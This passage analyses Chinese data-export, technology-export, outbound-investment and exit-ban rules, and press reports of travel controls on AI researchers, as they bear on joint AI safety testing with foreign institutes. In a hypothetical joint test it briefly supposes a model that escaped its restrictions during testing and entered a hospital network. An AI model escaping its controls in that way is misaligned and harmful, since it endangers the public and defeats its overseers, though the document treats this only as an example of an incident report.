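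Other exemptions are less clear. Liu Jinrui (2024), a researcher at the China Law Society, asked whether personal information that meets one of them is always exempt from the security assessment. His answer depends on how personal information relates to important data. A foreign government may be able to learn something about the country from a large enough collection of harmless personal records. In that case, an exemption meant to spare individuals' data from paperwork should not be enough to avoid the assessment.

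The State Council's regulation on network data security, in force since 1 January 2025, gave much of this greater legal force. It also added duties for holders of important data, who must name a person responsible for it, report on its risks every year and, with few exceptions, assess the risks before sharing it or processing it jointly with others, which fairly describes what many research projects do.

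The changes in 2026 were smaller. Measures that took effect on 1 January set out the details of certification, and in July China's action plan on AI cooperation (2026) proposed trusted cross-border data spaces in some fields and more sharing of cyber threat information. The plan is a policy statement and exempts nobody from the rules.

### Who decides that data is important

The 2025 regulation classes data as "important" if its leak or misuse could directly endanger national security or the public interest, and if it either belongs to a particular field, group or region or reaches a certain precision and scale. Without further guidance, no one could tell from this definition which files on a hard disk are covered.

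Guidance on which data is important comes in stages. A national coordinating body oversees the work, and each ministry and region draws up a catalogue for its own sector or area. Organisations must review their data and report what they think qualifies. The authority then confirms which of the reported data is important, and either tells the organisation or publishes the result. legal60's *China Releases New Regulation On Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2024) dates a recommended national standard on grading data to March 2024. The standard took effect that October.

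A detailed official list can be quite usable, because an engineer can check a file against its entries. Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024) is the list for the city's free trade zone. The important data it lists includes video from outside a car that shows faces or number plates and does not yet meet the state's processing requirements, and data showing how an area's car-charging network is running. Under Article 6 of the 2024 provisions, an organisation in the zone may send any data not on the zone's list abroad without an export procedure, but an institute outside the zone cannot rely on the list.

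Everyone else depends on Article 2, which requires organisations to identify and declare important data under the relevant rules. They do not have to apply for an assessment of data as important unless an authority has told them, or announced publicly, that it is.

Suppose an institute holds records of 50,000 attempts to make a model plan an attack on a power grid, and no authority has ever mentioned such records. The rules let the institute send them abroad without an assessment for important data. But the rules also require institutes to identify and report important data, so a cautious lawyer will ask why nobody reported these records. An organisation that unlawfully sends important data abroad can be fined between 100,000 and 1 million yuan, or up to 10 million in serious cases, and the managers responsible can be fined too. Refusing to send the records has no downside for the legal office,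 while asking the regulator may take months and may prompt it to designate them as important data.

I would not expect such an office to say yes very often, however favourable the second sentence is.

 

The published rules show only the incentive to refuse, though, and not how many institutions have given in to it.

### The technology catalogue and what counts as an export

The Ministry of Commerce first published its catalogue of controlled technologies in 2001. Nobody may export technologies it lists as prohibited, and exporting those it lists as restricted requires a licence (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*, 2025). The catalogue does not explain how officials decide whether to grant a licence (*Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,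 2025).

A separate State Council regulation on technology imports and exports sets out the procedure. The exporter applies to the commerce authorities, who have 30 working days to review the technology together with the science authorities. If they agree, they issue a letter of intent, and only then may the exporter begin substantive negotiations with the foreign party. Once the contract is signed, the licence takes up to another 15 working days. An institute that strictly followed this procedure could not negotiate a joint project on a restricted technology until the government had approved the export in principle.

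Until recently, few AI researchers had reason to worry about the list. The 2020 revision added recommendation algorithms and interactive AI interfaces, but not large language models. According to The Straits Times, the revision came after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

The regulation defines a technology export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, including through technical services. An engineer who teaches a foreign partner to reproduce a restricted training method over a week of video calls has therefore probably exported it, even if she never sends a file. A conference talk about a published paper is relatively safe, because the audience could have read the paper. Answering questions afterwards is riskier, because the speaker may explain what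 the paper left out.

The Ministry of Commerce's published answers (2026) offer the best available test. The ministry said that the core question in classifying the various ways of taking a model overseas was whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. By that test, the engineer in Singapore was fairly safe while she described what the model could do, but she would have been less safe if she had also explained how her team trained it.

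### The draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six that would be prohibited and 17 that would be restricted. The proposal was still a draft when Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described it on 20 November.

The entry that matters most for joint testing would require a licence to export a large model's core technology, which includes its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), key checkpoints, source code and architecture. A model falls under it by meeting any one of these conditions:

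- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as overall performance, volume of use, training efficiency or safety.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no released Chinese model that reached the first threshold. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold. Four models exceeded 2 trillion parameters, among them Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The ranking condition is the least clearly defined, because the draft names no ranking body and existing rankings differ. Under this condition, safety research could bring even a modest model under the controls by making it one of the ten safest in the world.

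Other entries cover tools that safety researchers use or study. They would prohibit the export of AI that generates malicious code above certain thresholds and can attack critical systems. They would require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities if it met specified benchmarks. Systems that detect deepfakes with at least 98% accuracy and recall would also need a licence, although defenders in every country want them.

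The draft also links the technology rules to the data rules. A model that a company offers as a service after training it on core data could not leave China, and one trained on important data would need a licence, even if the training data stayed in China. The Straits Times treated this condition and the 2-trillion-parameter threshold as one, but Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both treat them as separate. The law firm describes two exclusions. One is for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain in public. The other is for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, provided that this data does not substantially improve core research capabilities in the field, that the developer takes the necessary precautions, and that the model's output does not reproduce the data. An organisation that does not know which of its data is important will find that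 share hard to calculate.

The proposed controls have several generous exceptions. AI technology already in the public domain, through open-source release or a published paper, would fall outside them. For restricted technologies, the ministries propose automatic licences for activities including open-source release, joint research using overseas resources and work on international standards. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry as saying that such exports could proceed once registered. Letting foreigners use a restricted model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which passes questions to a model on the developer's servers, would not count as exporting it.

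Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign party take control of it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses that registration is not a licence. ChinaTalk noticed that the form also covers exports made without a contract, which suggests that officials are thinking about open-source releases and sharing within a company group. An informal exchange between two laboratories could also count as an export without a contract.

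Registration has worked quickly at least twice. Within a week of the announcement, a social media account run by the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). State media had an interest in reporting successes, and both companies are prominent enough to get prompt attention.

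### Staff and training under the outbound investment rules

Sending an expert can transfer a technology as effectively as sending a file. China's *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment* (2026), also called Order No. 837, took effect on 1 July 2026. Article 13 bars investors from using staff postings, technical guidance or cross-border training to transfer prohibited goods, technologies, services or data to another country. They need permission to transfer restricted ones in these ways. Mayer Brown (2026) thinks that some Chinese investors had previously regarded such arrangements as a legal grey area.

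The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* cites this article and the reported travel restrictions on AI researchers as signs that Beijing treats scientists as strategic assets. This is a reasonable reading of policy, but the two measures differ greatly in scope. Order No. 837 applies to people and organisations making outbound investments, which it defines as acquiring ownership, control, management rights or similar interests abroad, and a scientist does not acquire any of these by travelling to a workshop.

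Article 13 would matter if a Chinese company opened a safety laboratory in Singapore and sent its engineers to run it, or if a Chinese institute invested in a joint research centre in return for a share in its management. Even then, it restricts only the transfer of controlled technology and data. It sets no fine for violations and leaves punishment to other laws. Under those laws, some violations of the technology export rules can also lead to an exit ban.

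### Five things from one joint test

Suppose a Chinese institute and a British one agree to test whether a Chinese company's new model can break into computer systems. The model has 2.5 trillion parameters, and the company has not released it. The institutes want to exchange five kinds of material.

The test prompts are the easiest to share. Researchers wrote them, they contain no personal information, and no authority has designated them as important data, so the academic exemption covers them and the Chinese institute can send them. It should first remove any prompt that contains a working attack on real software, because rules in force since September 2021 prohibit anyone from giving an undisclosed software vulnerability to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. The institute could report a flaw to the American company that makes the software, but not to the institute's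 British partner.

User logs are much harder to share, even in small numbers. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and the law treats health and financial-account information as sensitive. The exemption for fewer than 100,000 people does not cover sensitive information, so sharing 500 conversations that mention a diagnosis would require a standard contract or certification, notice to the users and usually their consent. Logs with sensitive information on 10,000 people would need the full security assessment. The law does not apply to truly anonymised data, but a long conversation can identify its author without containing a name, and the institute would have to judge when it had removed enough. Logs from users abroad are simpler, because the company can process them in China and send them out again without any of these procedures, as long as it adds no Chinese personal information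 or important data.

The incident report describes how the model escaped its restrictions during a test and got into a hospital's network. If the report leaves out patients, staff and undisclosed flaws, and nobody has designated it as important data, the data rules allow the institute to send it abroad. But it describes a weakness in a system that the public depends on, which comes close to the definition of important data. If the institute has also reported the incident to a regulator, the secrecy rules may apply to what officials hold. Beijing and Washington are setting up a channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), but a channel between governments does not authorize an institute to write to its partner. A short account of the type of failure, without the target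 or the method of attack, would be safest to send and still useful.

The model's weights exceed the draft's parameter threshold. For now, the company must register before it licenses the British institute to use them abroad. If the final text of the revised catalogue keeps the entry, the company will need a licence once the catalogue takes effect. An automatic licence might be available for joint research using overseas resources, but the ministry does not say in its answers whether using British computers would be enough to qualify. The company could also let the British researchers use the weights on its own cloud servers abroad, an arrangement the ministry regards as relatively controllable and suitable for an automatic licence.

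API access would not require the licence. The British institute could ask the model thousands of questions and record its answers, but it could not examine the model's internals or retrain it to test whether its safeguards can be removed. If the company later publishes the weights, the institute can download them and do both. The unpublished checkpoints from earlier in training would remain controlled, although comparing them might show when the dangerous ability appeared.

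Published results can circulate freely, but it is unclear how the draft rules treat the act of publishing. They exclude technology that a paper has already put in the public domain, and they offer automatic licences for open-source release, but the ministry's answers do not mention a similar licence for publishing a paper. If the joint paper reports scores and general methods, it probably contains no controlled technology. If it describes the model's unpublished architecture, the company would be wise to ask the ministry before the Chinese authors send even a draft of the paper to their British colleagues.

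### How much joint safety work this leaves free

The Ministry of Commerce says that the great majority of AI technology will remain free to export. The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) also notes that the draft separates model weights from the services built on them. Much of what safety researchers now do together is indeed unrestricted. They can compare published methods, exchange ordinary test questions, query a model through an API and study any model whose weights are public. An employer that cites the export rules to forbid all of this is being more cautious than they require.

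The rules restrict testing more before a model's release than after it, because the public-domain exclusion does not yet apply. Yet a foreign partner's advice is most valuable before release, when the developer can still change the model or decide not to publish it. The proposed automatic licences may reduce the delay to a few days, but the ministries have not settled their terms. The licences would not apply to prohibited technologies, user logs or incident reports that a regulator considers important data.

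Open-weight releases make up for some of this. Foreign researchers can test a published Chinese model without asking anyone in China, and their findings may be more candid than a joint report. But according to ChinaTalk, developers who publish their weights usually withhold their training data and training code. The weights also come without the developer's account of what went wrong in training and which safeguards failed, which a foreign laboratory can get only from the people who worked on the model.

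## Published rules on who may leave China

Whether those people can travel to meet a foreign laboratory depends partly on who employs them. Officials and staff of public universities need permission for each work trip, under rules that many employers publish. Those rules do not cover staff of private companies. The press has reported that some of them need approval too, but no published text sets out this requirement. An exit ban, an order that stops a named person from leaving China, can apply to anyone.

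### How a professor gets permission for a work trip

A workshop in Geneva normally counts as official travel for a professor at a public university. China's Foreign Ministry described the approval procedure in *中国因公出国管理体制及因公护照介绍(2014)* (2017). The university asks a higher body with authority over foreign affairs to approve the trip. That body checks that the trip has a clear official purpose and that the right people are going. A separate review covers the traveller's criminal record, work performance and character. With both approvals, the university can apply for an official passport, which the traveller must hand back soon after coming home. Some universities, including Wuhan University, can approve certain trips themselves.

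Universities add conditions of their own:

- Changzhou University's rules of 2021 allow a trip only if it is in the university's annual plan.
- South China University of Technology's rules of 2016, which cover conference trips of up to 30 days, require staff to be selective about meetings and not to accept every invitation. The invitation has to come from a foreign counterpart organisation or a person of matching rank.
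- The University of Science and Technology of China's rules of 2021 apply to trips of less than 180 days and fix the countries and the route in advance.
- A notice from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics forbids staff to use private passports for work trips. It also warns that anyone who is late in returning the official passport or handing in the trip report may have trouble travelling again.

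An invitation sent to a professor six weeks before a workshop can easily come too late for the trip to be included in an annual plan. Inviting the same professor to three meetings in a year can also be difficult, because the Shanghai notice instructs frequent travellers to space out their trips to allow time for the paperwork.

Academics face looser travel rules than other state employees. In 2016 the central Party and government offices passed on guidance that separates researchers' academic trips from other official travel and lets the number and length of academic trips depend on the work. East China Normal University adopted it that July to support exchanges with foreign scholars. The China University of Petroleum's 2017 version lists what counts as academic exchange, including research, academic visits, duties in international academic organisations and "important" international academic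 conferences. It treats general exchanges between institutions as ordinary official travel.

An AI safety dialogue is hard to place in this division. A Track 2 meeting with retired generals and former diplomats may have no call for papers and no proceedings, so an administrator could reasonably refuse to call it an academic conference, and the trip would then lose the easier treatment. At the China University of Petroleum, the Party secretary bears the main responsibility for foreign affairs, and a cautious secretary has little reason to classify such a meeting as an academic conference.

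Most of these rules are older than the espionage law's revision, and some were unrelated to espionage. Wuhan University's 2014 rules forbid study tours and trips given as favours, which suggests that the university was worried about junkets. A professor who missed a dialogue in 2024 may therefore have been stopped by a 2014 rule against wasting public money.

Scholars don't need a passport to join a meeting by video, but some universities have required staff to get approval for online meetings hosted abroad. The travel rules cover only physical trips, so this requirement must come from a separate instruction. Where it applies, a scholar who can't travel may also be unable to join online.

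### Private trips and passports held by employers

Many state employers also control private travel, so their employees cannot easily avoid the procedure by taking a holiday and attending the workshop as private individuals. Reuters drew on official notices and interviews with more than a dozen people for an October 2023 report carried by The Japan Times (2023). Ten current and former employees of the state and state-linked companies said that travel curbs had widened since 2021 and were unrelated to COVID-19. They described bans, tighter limits on the frequency and length of trips, burdensome approvals, and confidentiality training before departure.

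The details varied by employer. Reuters found that a branch of the environment bureau in Wenzhou, an eastern city, let its staff go abroad once a year for at most a month. Some state employees had also received questionnaires meant to record their personal ties abroad. For a scientist, such ties might include a former supervisor or a co-author.

Universities have similar rules. According to Radio Free Asia's *China slaps travel restrictions on teachers, banking sector staff* (2024), an April 2023 notice required staff of Wuhan University's computer science department to hand over their passports "for safekeeping" within seven days of receiving them. Taizhou University, in Zhejiang province, required approval for private trips abroad. The Wuhan notice is more relevant to AI because it covers people whom a safety workshop might well invite.

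The South China Morning Post's *China's expanding travel curbs are cutting off more state workers* traces the first rule on employers holding senior officials' passports to 1999, when Beijing wanted to stop these officials from defecting or fleeing with embezzled money. Human Rights Watch found that the practice had since spread to lower-level staff, including those at schools, universities and hospitals. The authorities justify it as a way to prevent corruption and leaks of state secrets, though only the second reason has much to do with contact between scientists.

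Nobody outside the government knows how many people these controls cover. The South China Morning Post reported only that they are among the 167 million urban workers at non-private organisations. Published notices are also a poor guide. Many people interviewed for an August 2025 New York Times report, carried by Deccan Herald, said they had learned of the rules only by word of mouth. Enforcement was uneven, and one nurse affected by the restrictions said that nurses at other hospitals in her city still had their passports.

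An employer's refusal has a different legal status from an exit ban. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that travelling without the employer's approval, or failing to return a passport, is generally an internal matter between the employee and the organisation. Border officers do not enforce an employer's refusal, and the employer's approval does not protect an employee from an exit ban. In practice, a university can still stop a professor from travelling abroad by holding their passport.

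### Exit bans before 2026

The government has had the power to keep citizens in the country on security grounds for at least forty years. China's 1985 exit and entry law required the authorities to refuse permission to leave if the responsible State Council department believed the departure would harm national security or cause major losses to national interests.

The National People's Congress's *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), in force since July 2013, replaced the 1985 law. Most of the grounds for barring exit in Article 12 are familiar from other countries, covering criminal suspects, people who have not finished serving a sentence, and parties to unsettled civil cases whom a court has ordered to stay. Item 5 covers citizens who "may" endanger national security and interests, if a State Council department decides that they should not leave.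 The 1985 law covered people whose departure *would* do harm, so the newer wording lowered the threshold.

Human Rights Watch points out that Article 13 of the Passport Law also lets the authorities refuse a passport to a person whose departure they believe would harm national security or cause significant losses to national interests.

The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law gave the Ministry of State Security the power, under Article 33, to bar citizens temporarily from leaving China. The same article lets state security organs at provincial level or above stop anyone suspected of espionage from leaving. This second power also applies to foreigners, as Reuters noted in a report carried by SBS's *China is preventing tens of thousands of people from leaving the country*.

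None of these security grounds requires a conviction. Well before 2026, a State Council department could lawfully have stopped an AI scientist from leaving China for a workshop if it was willing to call the trip a possible danger to national security. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for information on export controls, cites press reports that the authorities had barred the chief executive of Manus, an AI company, from leaving China in March 2026, six months before Order No. 841 took effect.

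### What Order No. 841 added

Order No. 841 has 19 articles, and much of it deals with travel agents, visa fraud and people whom scammers lure abroad. Article 4 contains the new exit bans, which the table lists beside the older security grounds.

| Legal basis | Ground for the ban | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit and Entry Administration Law, Article 12(5) | The person may endanger national security and interests | State Council departments | Not stated |
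| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 33 | The person may harm national security, or seriously damage national interests, once abroad | Ministry of State Security | "A certain period" |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 33 | Suspicion of espionage | State security organs at provincial level or above | Not stated |
| Order No. 841, Article 4 | Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty |
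| Order No. 841, Article 4 | Unlawful or criminal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department or a provincial government | Six months to three years after return |
| Order No. 841, Article 4 | A breach of export control, technology trade or other rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Ministry of Commerce and other State Council departments | Not stated |

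The ban for unlawful acts abroad could apply to the engineer who warned two foreign colleagues over dinner in Singapore. If officials decided that her remark was unlawful and endangered national security, they could bar her from leaving China for up to three years from the day she came home. They would not have to wait for a court, because Article 4 requires only that a person "engages in" unlawful or criminal activity abroad, whereas it requires an earlier penalty in cases of document fraud.

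Order No. 841 also lets the government of the province where a person lives impose an exit ban, once an embassy or another body has verified the facts. Article 12(5) of the 2012 law gives this decision to central government departments. A provincial government has less reason than a ministry in Beijing to care whether an international dialogue goes well.

If she had also explained a restricted training method, the Ministry of Commerce could ban her from leaving China for an unlicensed export, with no stated time limit. Article 65 of the 2012 law requires the authority to lift a ban once the reason for it has gone, but the authority decides when that is. The duty to register some technology transfers, in force since October 2026, is another rule that a company's staff could break.

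Lawyers differ on how new Article 4 is. Han Kun's Chinese-language commentary of August 2026 presents Article 4's grounds for exit bans as additions to the 2012 law. Song and Guan, at the same firm, stress that Article 12(5) already provided a legal basis. They add that the order creates no general system of exit approval and does not let officials stop someone solely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC thinks the order supplies a clear legal basis for bans on security grounds. The order seems to have changed little about whom Beijing could stop, because Article 12(5) was already broad enough to cover most of these cases. But it specifies which conduct officials should look for and which office should act, and that may make bans more routine.

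Article 3 matters more to a scientist who has done nothing wrong. Travellers must give true and lawful reasons for their trip, and immigration officers may check those reasons by asking for documents and electronic data. Officers can refuse exit over a false statement, so a researcher who describes a trip to a safety workshop as tourism risks being stopped at the border as well as reprimanded by the university. Whoever writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, writing in the National Law Review, report fines of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan for organisations that issue false letters. An honest organiser has little to fear from this, but a vague letter that hides a sensitive agenda is now riskier.

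### The dispute over notice and discretion

Article 6 requires the authority that imposes a ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it and how to challenge it. The authority need not do so if telling the person could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, criticised this exception in an Associated Press report carried by ETV Bharat, *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026). Because the government defines national security so broadly, he said, people could easily face bans "without even these basic procedural protections promised in the text". His case is strong where the ban itself rests on national security, because an official who has just decided that an engineer endangers national security will find it easy to conclude that telling her about the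 ban might do so too. Xi's security doctrine also includes technological security, so the exception can cover the export-control ban.

Even where the exception does not apply, Article 6 does not say that notice must come before the restriction begins, though Song and Guan read the order as requiring this. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers warn that employees may get no advance notice. The authorities could lawfully let a scientist find out about a ban at passport control, the day before a workshop opens.

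The same lawyers noted that the government had issued no implementing rules or guidance. The order does not explain when a breach is likely to endanger industrial or technological security, so an employer cannot tell a minor paperwork failure from one that could stop an engineer from leaving China. Other critics objected to the broad drafting. In August 2026, United Daily News cited Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, as saying that the order greatly expands the government's power to restrict exit. It also reported a complaint that the word "may" lets officials ban people on a guess. That complaint is fair, but officials have been able to act on a mere possibility since 2013. Gao's point is stronger for the provinces' new role than for the central government's powers.

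The official reply came mainly from the Cyberspace Administration, whose rumour-rebuttal account published two posts on 10 September 2026, five days before the order took effect. According to a summary in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, the administration said that people had misread the order if they thought it would make leaving harder for ordinary people. It said that people travelling for tourism, family visits, business or study could get documents as before, and that the order targeted people who leave illegally, for instance to work in gambling or telephone fraud.

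Immigration police in Changsha gave the same assurance when the order took effect. An officer told the local press that "dissuading" a traveller from visiting a dangerous place, which Article 2 allows, is not a ban. Police at the city's service hall had just advised someone against visiting relatives in Afghanistan, but people with a legitimate need can still go. The Cyberspace Administration went further and claimed that travellers would get written reasons for dissuasion and could appeal, but neither is in Article 2. In any case, Article 2 concerns wars, epidemics and violent crime, and few AI workshops take place in places where those are the main risks.

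The officials' assurance is plausible for the great majority of travellers. Mainland residents made 176 million border crossings in the first half of 2026, up 10.7% on a year earlier, according to the National Immigration Administration's *China’s Cross-Border Trips Hit a Record 369 Million* (2026). Those figures predate the order, but they do not suggest that the government was trying to close the border. However, the total is so large that it would not visibly change even if every AI researcher in the country stopped travelling, since that would remove only a few thousand trips.

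One of these official rebuttals, printed in Beijing News, quotes the justice and public security ministries and the immigration administration on the order's purpose. Alongside fraud and gambling, they list people who leave in breach of the rules and then illegally transfer technology abroad, endangering industrial and technological security. The officials and their critics therefore agree more than their tone implies. The critics fear that officials will interpret "illegal transfer" too widely. A promise to holidaymakers does not answer that fear, because an AI engineer travelling to discuss an unreleased model is not the kind of ordinary traveller the officials had in mind.

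### How often the authorities use exit bans

The legal texts do not show how many scientists the authorities have stopped from leaving. The best available count comes from Reuters, which searched the Supreme People's Court's database and found that cases mentioning exit bans rose eightfold between 2016 and 2022. Most were civil cases, so the rise probably reflects unpaid debts more than espionage. Reuters found no cases involving national security, but a ministry can impose a security ban without going to court, so such bans may not appear in court records.

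None of the grounds for stopping someone from leaving in the 2012 law, the Counter-Espionage Law or Order No. 841 mentions attending a conference. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers also note that the order does not directly restrict travel by researchers or engineers. An official who wanted to stop a scientist from going to a conference would have to rely on something she had said or sent, or on a prediction of what she might say. The texts do not show whether any official has done so. If the authority used the exception in Article 6, the scientist might not know why she could not leave.

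## Press reports of travel controls on AI researchers and executives

Under the published rules, most engineers at private AI companies can attend conferences abroad without asking permission. Between February 2025 and September 2026, however, several news organisations reported that officials or employers had begun to control such trips. Most of what outsiders know about these controls comes from anonymous sources.

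The reports describe four kinds of control, and outlets that repeat them often mix them up:

- Advice: officials recommend against a trip, but the person may still go.
- Notice: the person tells the authorities about the trip beforehand and may have to describe it afterwards.
- Approval: the person may not go until somebody in authority agrees.
- Ban: the person may not leave China for as long as it lasts.

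For someone organising a safety dialogue, the travel control that matters most is a change from requiring notice to requiring approval. A scientist who needs approval cannot promise to come when invited, as they could if they only had to give notice.

### Advice and notice in 2025

On 28 February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Timsina (2025) summarised the article for Reuters in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. Officials were discouraging executives in AI and other sensitive industries, such as robotics, from visiting the US and its allies unless the trip was absolutely necessary. Executives who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and, on their return, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met.

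The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* reports that authorities gave these instructions in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, the eastern province where Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters. The instructions were not an outright ban. Nover (2025) noted that they came a few weeks after Xi had met top AI leaders and urged them to keep a "sense of national duty".

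The reported debriefings are plausible because key units already had to interview their staff after foreign trips. In the Journal's account, however, the travelers reported to the authorities and not just to their employer.

The Journal gave two examples of trips that did not happen. In one, Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, declined an invitation to the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. His absence is relevant to AI safety exchanges because the summit was the third in a series of government summits that began with Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The summaries of the article do not say that officials told him to refuse. He may have had other reasons to stay at home, since DeepSeek had released R1, the model that made it famous, only the month before.

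The founder of another large Chinese AI start-up, whom the Journal did not name, cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. This is better evidence that officials were keeping people at home, because the sources gave the reason for the cancellation. It also shows that official "advice" may be close to an order in practice, since a founder whose company depends on regulators' goodwill will find it hard to ignore their recommendations.

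The advice restricted travel out of China, not contact with foreigners in general. The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* contrasts it with foreign minister Wang Yi's statement that participants from all over the world were welcome at an AI summit China planned for that summer. Organisers could therefore avoid the problem by meeting Chinese executives in Shanghai, although the espionage law would apply to what people said there.

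### The passports at DeepSeek

The first report of a control at a particular company came two weeks after the Journal's article. According to The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, DeepSeek executives had in the previous weeks barred some of the staff who research and develop its models from traveling abroad freely. The Information's index dates the article to 14 March 2025, so the limits probably began in February or early March.

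Some later accounts give the wrong year for the start of DeepSeek's travel controls. In May 2026 The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* said that the controls had begun at DeepSeek "earlier this year". But it also said that staff began handing in their passports in March, shortly after the release of R1, which came out in January 2025. DeepSeek's controls therefore began in March 2025, more than a year, not two months, before the first report of travel approvals across several private firms.

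Firstpost's *Why DeepSeek has banned its employees from leaving China* (2025), citing The Information, says that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of some employees, including people in research and development. NDTV, also citing The Information, adds that this was to stop key employees from leaving the country without approval. If so, DeepSeek's staff needed their employer's approval to leave, and Firstpost's headline was wrong to call this a ban.

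It is less clear whether the company or the government wanted the travel limits. The Information attributed them to company executives. It said the government of Zhejiang had separately begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. Some outlets then merged the company's actions with the government's. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* says in its headline that China had taken strong measures against DeepSeek, but its text says that High-Flyer took the passports.

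The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* was more careful and said that nobody had confirmed where the restrictions came from. It also reported that DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time, so the number of passports was small, although the staff included some of the best model developers in the country.

A company has its own reasons to stop such engineers from travelling abroad, since a rival could hire them or learn from them. High-Flyer may also have acted because officials had asked it to, or because it expected them to ask. Whatever the reason, an engineer without a passport cannot attend meetings abroad.

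### The ban on the Manus founders

The one clear report of a travel ban concerns the sale of Manus, a company that started in China and moved to Singapore. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. According to Fortune (2026), Meta also said that Manus would close its operations in China, and Chinese authorities quickly announced a review of the deal.

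On 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's founders, both based in Singapore, from leaving China. According to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, summoned Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, to a meeting in Beijing, where officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave.

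The Standard reported in *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* that the ban would last while regulators reviewed the deal, and that the two men could still travel inside China. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said the next day that he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

A month later the planning commission blocked the sale. Dylan Loh, a political scientist at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, said the decision showed Beijing was prepared to "securitise the AI space", a comment reproduced in NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026). His description fits the blocked sale better than the exit ban because, as Fortune pointed out, Beijing routinely stops people from leaving when they may face an investigation, whatever their industry.

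The case therefore provides little evidence about whether officials object to scientific meetings. It does show that the authorities can keep a chief scientist from attending any meeting abroad for a reason unrelated to the meetings. It may also make Chinese researchers who live overseas hesitate to attend a dialogue in China, because Xiao and Ji lost their freedom to travel after coming to Beijing for a meeting.

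### Approval for staff of private firms

Bloomberg reported broader controls on 26 May 2026, in an article carried by The Straits Times. Government agencies had begun to require approval for overseas trips by selected people who do advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The agencies had already told some start-up founders, researchers and executives that they were affected. Bloomberg could not establish how many people across the industry would need approval, how senior they had to be or which jobs the agencies might add.

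The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* presents the requirement as a continuation of the 2025 advice, but the two differ in important ways. Executives could lawfully disregard the advice, at least in theory, whereas people who need approval have to wait for an answer. The advice also concerned the United States and its allies, while Bloomberg describes the approval requirement as covering overseas travel in general. Attending a workshop in Singapore or Geneva, which the earlier advice did not obviously cover, would now require permission.

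Bloomberg did not report how the agencies enforce the requirement. They may give border officers the names, or they may rely on employers and on people's fear of the consequences. If border officers do not have the names, a person who leaves without permission might pass through the airport easily and have trouble only after returning.

The requirement could also weaken the companies it is supposed to protect. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers may have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers, presumably before anyone considers them important. Earlier that month, Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, had similarly said that incentives matter more than coercion for keeping talent, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026).

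On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by The Business Times, that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. The agencies had recently begun telling prominent founders and the heads of strategically important companies about the wider rule. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether every listed person's family had to comply, but they said Beijing planned to add more people over time. This is the latest known report of a new travel control on AI staff.

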